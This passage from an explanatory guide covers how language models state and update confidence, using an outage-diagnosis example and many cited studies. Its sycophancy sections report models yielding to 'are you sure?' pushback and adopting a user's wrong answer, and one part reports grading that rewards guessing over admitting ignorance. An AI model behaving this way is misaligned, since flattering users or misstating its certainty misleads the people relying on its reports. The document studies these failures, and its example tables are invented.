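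A model may recognise that two papers share a source and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial. In three test cases, such as one with two papers from one trial of a migraine drug and a third paper from another trial, the model identified the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when asked in a separate request to combine the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. Labelling the papers by trial and telling the model to combine them by trial removed this error in both of the later cases where the researchers tried it, and the model still gave credit to the other trial. Five cases are few, but they show that asking a model whether papers share a source is not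 enough to establish that it has allowed for the overlap.

How the engineer divides the text can also matter. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words of evidence from a single source, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the evidence into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to its rival, by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

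Four records also add headers and labels, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with those held constant, and the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. In another test, with invented products, the effect sometimes reversed. Presenting four sources separately instead of merged raised Qwen3-8B's figure by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. They measured token probabilities for two prepared answers, so written percentages may behave differently. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, putting the reports under source headings changed the average error by less than 0.002. Current models may be less sensitive to layout, at least when the prompt states how the reports depend on one another.

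### When an opinion is evidence

The engineer adds, "I think it was the release," and the model's stated confidence rises again. This may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. The rise alone doesn't prove it, because the engineer's opinion can also be evidence.

In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues tried to separate deference to the user from ordinary updating on someone's opinion. They asked for a posterior in three versions of the same prompt. The first contained only the evidence, the second added that a named third person believed the claim, and the third replaced that person with "I". Any further rise from the second version to the third measures deference to the user in particular. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether they were acceptable in a given country.

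The paper reports average shifts in log odds. Applied to a figure of 60%, and reading the logarithms as natural ones, they come to this:

| | Evidence only | A third person believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60% | 59% | 83% |

GPT-4o mini shifted toward an opinion mostly because somebody held it, and hardly more when that person was the user. Llama 3.2 1B shifted heavily toward the user's opinion but not toward a third party's. Nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more, so treating the two differently was unjustified.

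The version with a third person is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning a supporter of only one side hints at what the user thinks, which would make the comparison understate deference. The rise in confidence it produces may also be unjustified, because a stranger who has seen the same evidence as the model may have nothing to add. In real use, the comparison can instead overstate deference, since an engineer who wrote the faulty code knows more than a stranger and deserves more weight.

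An opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose the engineer initially blamed the release in 70 of the 100 past outages that a release caused and in 40 of the 100 that had other causes. The ratio is 1.75, so her guess should raise confidence from 60% to 72%.

This applies only if her guess is independent of the information the model already has. If she formed it by reading the log, the relevant ratio is the one among outages with similar logs, which may be close to 1. If she based it on the model's own 80%, it adds no evidence and the figure shouldn't change. Repeating the guess or stating it more forcefully adds no evidence either. If she has a reason the model hasn't been given, such as a test that somebody skipped before the release, she should give that fact instead of her opinion, because the model can then use it directly.

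Models may also weigh disagreement and agreement differently. Kumaran and colleagues compared how much their models changed their confidence with how much an ideal Bayesian would have, if told how accurate the advice was. Opposing advice moved the models' confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

### "Are you sure?"

A bare "are you sure?" contains no facts about the outage. If the engineer asks it after every answer, she is as likely to ask it when the model is right as when it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she asks only when she has private doubts, the question is faint evidence against the answer. The question may also prompt the model to reason further, which can justify a change in its stated confidence, but these changes should average about zero over many cases, so if the figure falls every time she asks,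 the model is responding to pressure.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten older models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked the bare question. Uncertainty explains part of such yielding, since a model that was nearly undecided has little reason to keep its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore looked separately at questions on which a model had shown no uncertainty, and most of the yielding remained. Mistral 3.2 24B gave in to pushback on 19.8% of all economics questions and on 13.5% of those where it had shown no uncertainty. For Qwen 2.5 32B on medical diagnosis, the rates were 52.3% and 48.9%.

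*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of pressure in a user's reply from the effect of any answer the reply contains. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after the question was repeated once. Further repeats corrected only two of them, whereas stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95%. Stating a plausible wrong answer often turned right answers into wrong ones, so the model was following whatever answer the user named.

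Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's written confidence fell as the conversation went on, both when the user merely asked again, which left accuracy unchanged, and when the user supplied the right answer, which raised accuracy. The probability the model gave to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns. A drop in written confidence after "are you sure?" may therefore reflect only the length of the conversation. This result comes mainly from one small, old model, and it is not yet known whether current leading models do the same.

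Confidence can also stay level while the answer changes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports that three identical assertions could make models that read images and text abandon a correct answer, although no model's average confidence moved by more than 7.9 points. A user who watches only the percentage would miss a switch from "the release, 90%" to "a failed disk, 90%", which takes at least 19 decibans of evidence against the release.

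Recording the model's stated confidence before responding to it makes such changes visible. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model itself write down its claims and confidence before it reads the user's reply.

### Checks to run on the log

The engineer can test for all these faults by changing the evidence when she knows how the change should affect the model's confidence. In this invented example, the model's stated confidence averages 60% without the log and 80% with it, again over repeated fresh conversations.

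| What the prompt contains | Correct figure | Model's average |
|---|---|---|
| The log twice | 80% | 84% |
| The log and a paraphrase of it | 80% | 88% |
| The log below the description of the outage instead of above it | 80% | 79% |
| A log from an unrelated service, and not the real one | 60% | 66% |
| "I think it was the release", and no log | 72%, on her record | 75% |

Her earlier answers varied enough that differences of less than about 5 points could be noise, so only the paraphrase and the unrelated log clearly moved the figure when they shouldn't have. The paraphrase added 2.6 decibans but no new information. If the model's 80% came from a conversation that also included her colleague's summary, part of that rise came from counting the same evidence twice.

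The unrelated log serves as a placebo. It added 1.1 decibans, perhaps because the model treats anything she pastes in as relevant. Subtracting that from the 4.3 decibans for the real log leaves 3.1 (after rounding), which raises confidence from 60% to 76% instead of 80%. Metales and colleagues saw a larger effect of this kind when they placed three copies of a report among seven reports about other claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the false claim rose from 76% to 99%.

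It is safest to reorder whole items, because the order of lines inside a log may itself be evidence. Igoe and colleagues found small order effects in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but there were reversals in Qwen3-8B, so any smaller model is probably worth checking.

She should also test the opposite of the bare opinion. On her record, "I don't think it was the release" has a ratio of 30/60, or 0.5, so it should lower the model's confidence from 60% to 43%. A model whose confidence rises to 75% after one opinion and drops to 20% after the other is giving too much weight to disagreement.

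A model that ignores all evidence would pass every check in which the figure should stay the same, so gpt-6-luna's habit of repeating the starting probability would look like good judgement. The engineer therefore needs one more version that adds new, relevant evidence. If she tells the model that the service recovered within a minute of the change being withdrawn, the figure should rise well above 80%.

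## Judging confidence expressed in words

Nearly all the checks so far need a percentage, but a model usually answers in words unless asked for one. After reading the log, it might write that the release was "very likely" the cause, or that the timeouts "strengthen my view". The engineer can test these phrases too, but they are less precise than numbers, and she first has to work out what they mean.

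### What a phrase can carry

"Very likely" may mean a range of probabilities, such as 80% to 95%, in which case outcomes can show it to be wrong. It may only rank claims, so that those called "very likely" should come true more often than those called "likely", but at no particular rate. Or it may only be tone, and the model would have written it whatever the log contained.

A model can sound confident without using a probability word. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that separates explicit markers, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as giving details or mentioning someone's expertise. "The new retry code never releases its database connections, so the pool ran out at 14:07" is detailed and has no hedge, so most readers would take it as close to certain. If the engineer collects only hedging words, she will miss the model's most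 confident statements.

Other phrases commit the model to almost nothing. "It is possible that the release caused the outage" is true at 2% and at 70%.

### Kent's airfield and official scales

Intelligence analysts had this problem long before language models. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that wrote forecasts for American policymakers, describes an officer presenting aerial photographs. The officer reports a new airfield, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the other side will make it part of its system of strategic bases. The airfield is visible in the photographs. The other two statements are judgements, and only "almost certainly" gives the listener any idea of the odds.

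In 1951 Kent's office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind, and was alarmed to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75% (give or take 12 points) and "almost certain" meant about 93% (give or take 6). According to the CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay, his attempt to put numbers on such judgements did not prevail. Wark's CIA survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

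The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, publishes its own scale for probability words. "Likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, "very likely" means 90 to 100%, and "virtually certain" means 99 to 100%. The Panel also grades its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, by the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. A model's "high confidence" could mean either a high probability or strong evidence. These can differ, since someone with excellent evidence that a coin is fair would still give heads a probability of only 50%.

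A scale that assigns probabilities to words helps only readers who know it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges from a table in which "impossible" covers every confidence up to 10%. An engineer who takes "impossible" literally would rule out a cause to which such a model assigns a 10% chance.

### A test for the engineer's model

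Since nobody has published a scale for her model, she can measure one from her 200 past outages.

1. Give the model each outage with its log and ask what caused it, without mentioning probability. Record the phrase it attaches to the release, and count an unhedged statement as a category of its own.
2. Ask several colleagues what probability each phrase conveys. Show them the sentence but not the outage, so that they judge the wording and not the evidence.
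3. Ask the model for a percentage on the same claim in separate conversations. If it writes the number beside the phrase, it can simply choose one to fit the other.
4. Compare both sets of numbers with the incident reviews.

These are invented results:

| Model's wording about the release | Outages | Readers' median (middle half of readers) | Model's average number | Release to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
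| No hedge | 20 | 97% (90–99%) | 89% | 16 (80%) |
| "Very likely" | 50 | 88% (80–92%) | 80% | 35 (70%) |
| "Likely" | 40 | 70% (60–75%) | 65% | 22 (55%) |
| "Possibly" | 50 | 40% (20–50%) | 44% | 19 (38%) |
| "Unlikely" | 40 | 15% (10–25%) | 23% | 8 (20%) |

The phrases are in the right order, since the share of outages caused by the release falls with each row. Those near the top express too much confidence. Readers take "very likely" to mean 88%, but the release was the cause in only 70% of those outages.

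The model's own number for these outages averaged 80%, so readers added 8 points of that 18-point gap when they turned the phrase into a number. The other 10 points arose because the model's number was too high. Training the model to choose milder phrases could fix the 8 points, but the other 10 would need the kind of correction that a reliability diagram suggests. With 50 outages, chance can shift the observed share by about 13 points either way, so the readers' 88% is clearly too high, but the model's 80% might be right.

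Averages can also hide disagreement between the wording and the number. Across all the outages for which the model writes "very likely", the numbers it gives in separate conversations might average 80%, even if it gives 55% for one outage and 95% for another. The engineer should therefore also compare the wording with the number for each outage, using the average of several numerical answers.

If she has no colleagues to spare, a second model can assign the numbers, but she needs to compare a sample of its readings with people's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but read them as higher probabilities. Neither asking for an explanation nor using a larger model reliably corrected this. The second model's ratings also depend on its instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model rate how decisive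 300 hedged answers sounded. Its ratings had a correlation with human ratings of the same hedges of 0.67 using their own instructions, compared with 0.21 using an earlier study's setup.

### Do hedges follow the model's own uncertainty?

A phrase could be useful even if a model uses it with an unusual meaning, as long as that meaning stays the same. Researchers have tested this by comparing a model's wording with how often the model makes the same claim when asked again.

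Liu, Yona and colleagues did so for 16 models and ten sets of questions. They asked each question 20 more times, took the share of those answers that supported a claim as the model's confidence in it, and scored how closely the wording matched. For an answer with $N$ claims, where $d_n$ is how decisive claim $n$ sounds and $c_n$ is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert d_n - c_n\rvert$$

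The score for a whole set of questions gives each level of confidence equal weight. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, and these models behaved roughly that way, often answering without hedging even when their answers varied widely. Telling them to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

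That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the score rewards hedging in general, whether or not the hedges fall in the right places. If a set of questions covers every level of confidence, a model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75, although its wording would convey nothing. No model reached 0.75 on any set. A rank correlation between decisiveness and consistency avoids this fault, and for 14 of the 16 models it lay between −0.22 and 0.23. These models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old.

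In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested newer models and dropped the assumption that a model's "perhaps" should match a person's. For each of 13 models, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences containing a given hedge, then checked whether that average predicted consistency elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. A table like the engineer's therefore has some value for further outages, but she shouldn't use it to interpret "very likely" in a contract review.

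Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, missing by 8 and 12 points. However, its hedges differed very little in average consistency, so the small misses may mean only that it used all its phrases for about the same level of confidence.

For most models, the order of the phrases stayed fairly consistent across question sets. Much of this consistency came from the easy distinction between answers with a hedge and answers without one. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged answers, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The presence of a hedge is therefore better evidence of doubt than the choice between "probably" and "likely".

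A model can repeat the same mistake 20 times, so consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared wording with correctness instead. They compiled human readings of 115 phrases, each averaged over about 336 ratings, and used them to score how confident models' answers sounded. In seven of eight tests, more confident wording predicted correctness better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, it did worse than chance.

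They then fitted the phrase values that best explained which answers were right. They report that models' values differ substantially from human ones, and that models often use words like "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to them. The fit pooled mathematics, science and medicine, so a phrase's value may partly depend on which questions it appeared in. The prompt also supplied a list of phrases, and a model might choose differently without one. Despite these limits, human readings such as Kent's are an unsafe guide to how often a model is right when it says "almost certain", even where those readings rank the phrases correctly.

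Training seems to affect whether a model expresses doubt in words at all. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) trained a small model on classical Chinese, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A signal of uncertainty in the model's internal activity grew stronger as training went on, but the model never began to express doubt.

### "More confident now"

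"I'm more confident now" means only that the posterior is higher than the prior, which implies that the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1. The statement fits a rise from 60% to 61% as well as a rise from 60% to 99%.

The engineer can test whether the model's stated changes in confidence go in the right direction. Suppose the model called the release a "likely" cause of 120 outages before it was given the logs. After reading them, it wrote that it was more confident in 60 cases, less confident in 30 and unchanged in 30. If the release caused 39 of the 60 outages where confidence rose (65%) and 11 of the 30 where it fell (37%), the changes go in the right direction, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires some cases where confidence fell, because if the model wrote "this strengthens my view" after every log, she would have no second group to compare.

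She can't test the size of the increase, because the model hasn't stated one, but she can use her records to measure how much higher the odds were that the release was to blame when the model said "more confident". If the release was to blame in 15 of the 30 unchanged cases, it caused 65 of all 120 outages, for odds of 1.18. Among the "more confident" cases the odds were 1.86, which is 1.57 times as high, or about 2 decibans. This figure is rough because there are so few cases, and it only describes her records, since no value would have contradicted the model.

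The size of an increase is nearly as uncertain when a model changes from one phrase to another. On Kent's scale, "probable" covers 63 to 87% and "almost certain" covers 87 to 99%. Moving from the first to the second could require no evidence, if the model was already at 87%, or 17.6 decibans, if it went from 63% to 99%. Moving between the midpoints, 75% and 93%, would require 6.5 decibans.

The wording can also stay the same through a large update. A writer who uses the strongest phrase that applies on the climate panel's scale would write "likely" at both 67% and 89%. That is a rise of 6 decibans, more than the 4.3 from the log. The same writer would switch to "very likely" between 89% and 91%, a rise of only 1 deciban.

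The user's language may also affect what the model writes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user's words were anxious. If the engineer asks calmly before the log and in a panic after it, her tone could account for some of the change in the model's wording.

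### How people read a model's confidence

Readers form an impression of whether an answer is right from the whole reply, and rarely consult a table of phrases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how accurate that impression is. Their 301 participants read questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

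When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the token probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. So the models had information about which answers were more likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. The participants' estimates were also too high on the multiple-choice questions. The study may exaggerate this error, because the researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly. The models got only about half of them right, so someone used to a more reliable assistant would guess too high.

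A further experiment varied the wording and length of the model's explanations. People's confidence in an answer was lowest when the model was told to write "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", which is no real difference.

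Models often write more when they have more to discuss. If the model answers in two lines before seeing the log and two pages afterward, a reader may become more confident merely because the second answer is longer. The engineer can guard against this by asking for replies of the same length both times.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probability. They kept only the ratings in which the phrase a participant saw happened to match that probability. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No one tested a system that chose its wording this way, and the participants' own answers didn't become more accurate.

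People may also assume in advance that an agent is confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments. In most of them, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. Some choices supposedly came from another person and others from a robot or an algorithm, but the same rules generated all of them.

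The robot scored 54 on average and the person 46. When the only difference was the label "computer algorithm", the scores were 57 and 48. The gap shrank to 4 points on general-knowledge questions, and the scores did not differ overall when the agents judged emotions in faces. Participants also gave up their own choice more often when an algorithm gave the contrary advice.

The last experiment points to a cause. Participants first watched one artificial agent do well and another do badly. When both agents later performed identically, participants rated the first as more confident, 59 against 55. Colombatto and Fleming conclude that people infer confidence partly from how accurate they expect the agent to be, and suggest telling users how accurate a system is overall. The agents in these experiments wrote no text, so we don't know how large the effect is when a chatbot writes "probably". The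 engineer could still follow the advice by adding her own record of the system's accuracy to the reply, so that her colleagues read "very likely (right in 35 of 50 past outages)".

### Numbers or words

The best argument for using words is that numbers can be falsely precise. If a model's stated confidence varies by 5 points across repeated answers, the last digit of "73%" means nothing, and "probably" is arguably more honest. Words also suit ordinary conversation, and Liu and Cohan cite studies in which verbal confidence helped users judge a model's credibility better than numerical confidence did.

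A vague phrase leaves the figure uncertain, so each reader has to choose one. In the engineer's table, half of her colleagues read "very likely" as something outside 80 to 92%. Rounding and giving a range deal with false precision better, because "about 75%, give or take 10 points" admits the uncertainty and can still turn out wrong. Any calculation also needs a number, because nobody can multiply "likely" by a likelihood ratio.

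How much this matters depends on the decision. If withdrawing the release takes five minutes and the engineer would do it at any probability of fault above 30%, "very likely" is precise enough. But suppose she would wake the database team only if the release were less than 75% likely to be at fault. She would not wake them if she read "very likely" as 88%, as her colleagues do, but she would if she used the recorded figure of 70%.

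## Where the figures come from and how they are corrected

The engineer's records show that her model is right about 70% of the time when it says "very likely" and about 60% of the time when it writes 80%, but they don't show why. The reason affects whether a correction fitted to last year's outages will work on the next one, and whether a method that corrects the 80% will also correct the rise from 60% to 80%.

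### What could produce an 80%

The simplest explanation is that the model imitates its training text. That text contains many engineers who describe a fault and say they are 80% sure of the cause, so the model might write 80% because similar figures often follow similar descriptions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The narrow set of round figures that Dai and Wang found fits this explanation.

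Alternatively, the figure may reflect an internal assessment that the model forms while producing its answer. Or it may depend on how often the model would give the same answer if the question were rerun. A model that would name the release as the cause in nearly every rerun would then write a high figure, even if it was wrong every time. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. For example, it might convert an internal signal into whichever round number a person would write.

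### A signal stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the text Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. The model gave short answers to trivia questions, then rated its confidence by choosing from a fixed set of classes, without writing out any reasoning. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal activity, and revises it layer by layer. This activity can depend on earlier text but not on later text, so the researchers could alter it at the line break after the answer and see whether the rating changed.

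- They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the rating, and pushing the other way lowered it.
- They replaced the activity for the words of the answer with an average, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence.
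- They copied the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. A copy from another high-confidence question didn't have this effect.

The same changes had no effect one position later. They also worked at the colon just before the rating, but only in later layers. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms an assessment as it answers, stores it beside the answer and retrieves it when the rating is due. They also report that the stored activity explains much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities don't explain.

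This is good evidence against pure imitation, since the rating depended on something specific to each answer. The line break can't be the only source of the confidence, because restoring it recovered only part. A stored assessment can be wrong. Gemma's ratings put a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 12 points.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

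In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models' internal activity contains better information about their errors than their stated confidence does. They tested three families of small models on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They had each model answer each question up to 50 times to measure how often it was right, and fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict that success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

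A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Its weights were almost perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state.

The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings if the activity they read is correlated.

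Their steering experiment is more persuasive. Adding the confidence direction raised Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. The questions were the same, so stated confidence can move across most of the scale without any new evidence. The experiment doesn't show how often such shifts happen in ordinary use.

Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking for confidence. When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply, the directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63 (in a different layer). Miao and Ungar therefore recommend asking for confidence in a separate call. Michael and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were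 better calibrated than others, so the problem may be confined to small models without that training. A separate call costs little, so the engineer can use one anyway.

Their proposed correction also takes two passes, first reading the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and then steering the stated confidence to match. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven, but the method needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't provide.

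### What trained confidence follows

If a model contains information about its errors, training might teach it to report that information. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the models' written confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from a change of format, because the trained confidence was read from an added probe instead of written as a number.

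The researchers then asked what the trained confidence was following. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave the correct option. Its consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on one option, right or wrong. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_j$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1%.

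On medical questions about topics absent from the training set, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated accuracy on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medical questions. Confidence on individual questions was also closer to consistency the less the question resembled the training data.

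Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so its internal state doesn't distinguish the two. They suggest it can tell them apart better on questions close to its training data because it has learned which kinds of question it gets wrong, as an outside observer could. They tested only small models answering factual questions without reasoning, and reasoning might reveal some errors that can't be detected in an immediate answer.

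If the engineer's model always attributes incidents caused by an expired certificate to the release, her incident reviews will reveal the mistake, but general training in confidence is unlikely to.

### Beliefs that models state and act on

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared the internal and written beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed probability. The researchers estimated hidden facts, such as those probabilities, by probing the model's internal activity, and also asked the model for its own estimates. The probes were more accurate than the model's written answers in four of five comparisons.

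The internal updates' early lead in following Bayes' rule didn't last. Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The engineer therefore couldn't get perfect Bayesian updates by reading a model's internal activity, especially late in a long conversation.

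A probe trained on the right answers may also do some of the inference itself. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw history of the game. It did nearly as well as the original probe for the opponent's probabilities, which are little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance for two quantities that require more inference, so the model's own processing had contributed something to those.

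The models also made poor use of their internal estimates. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to perfect play. Putting the internal estimates into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently improve their results.

A model's written confidence can predict its behaviour better than it predicts whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, rated their confidence and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In the models that didn't reason first, numerical confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 51 to 68% of the time. It was usually much better at separating the answers a model showed from those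 it withheld, by up to 25 percentage points. Token probabilities were about equally good at both.

This could happen even if the written figure only estimated correctness, because the model might withhold every answer below some threshold. The study therefore removed the part of written confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer but hardly predicted whether the answer was right. So when the stated confidence of the engineer's model rises from 60% to 80%, some of the rise may reflect a greater tendency to keep the answer.

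*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* proposes another test, set in medical diagnosis. It gives conditions under which a model's decisions show that its stated probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. A simple version would apply to outages. Suppose the model recommends withdrawing a release that it says is 60% likely to have caused an outage, but keeping one that it says is 80% likely to have caused another. If the consequences of each choice are the same in both cases, no rational agent could hold both beliefs. The engineer can look for such reversals without knowing what caused either outage.

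### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Yax and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the view that training and testing practices encourage models to make things up, because they reward always giving an answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it would score best by always guessing. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

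Right-or-wrong grading also ignores the stated confidence. A right answer earns one point whether the model writes 60% or 100%, so other parts of training can push the figure up without penalty. Miao and Ungar cite evidence that training on instructions and human preferences moves written confidence closer to the top of the scale. *Position* cites work in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, made calibration worse. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* compared three models before and after instruction training and found that their confidence in their answers changed consistently, although their accuracy changed little.

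In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues report that training on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning can both improve the calibration of stated confidence in reasoning models. The engineer therefore can't infer that a model is overconfident just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a correction

Some corrections can be applied to a finished model, and others require training it. Some correct a stated confidence level, such as the 80%, and others correct a change in confidence, such as the rise from 60% to 80%.

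| Correction | What it needs | Levels | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Past cases with known outcomes | Corrects the scale but not the ranking | Shrinks or stretches them all alike |
| Training with a proper score | A model one can train, and questions with answers | Can improve calibration and ranking | Only indirectly |
| Training on an ideal reasoner's answers | A model one can train, and problems with exact solutions | Little direct evidence | Improves how the model combines evidence |
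| Outside calculation, model's likelihoods | A prior and likelihoods from the model | Keeps errors in the prior | Correct arithmetic on possibly bad inputs |
| Outside calculation, counted likelihoods | Past cases with both evidence and outcome recorded | Often improves calibration | Right size if the counts are sound and overlaps allowed for |

### Rescaling on past cases

Rescaling converts each stated figure into a corrected one with a formula fitted to known outcomes. A common version, called Platt scaling, works in log odds:

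$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Fitting the formula to the engineer's reliability table for 200 outages gives an $a$ of about −0.25 and a $b$ of about 0.6 (with natural logarithms). A stated 60% then becomes 50%, and a stated 80% becomes 64%. The table suggested correcting 80% to 60%, but that figure came from only 50 outages, while the formula uses all 200.

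Like the row-by-row correction of her table, this formula can't improve discrimination as long as $b$ is positive. It also can't restore information lost to rounding. If the model writes 95% for every outage, they all get the same corrected figure.

Rescaling confidence levels also changes the updates between them. The corrected update is the corrected log odds after the model reads the log minus the corrected log odds before, so $a$ cancels and the stated update is multiplied by $b$. The 4.3-deciban update from the log becomes 2.6 decibans. But the engineer chose $b$ to correct levels, and the right multiplier for updates may differ. In the earlier invented example, that multiplier was about 0.4, which would reduce the update to 1.7 decibans.

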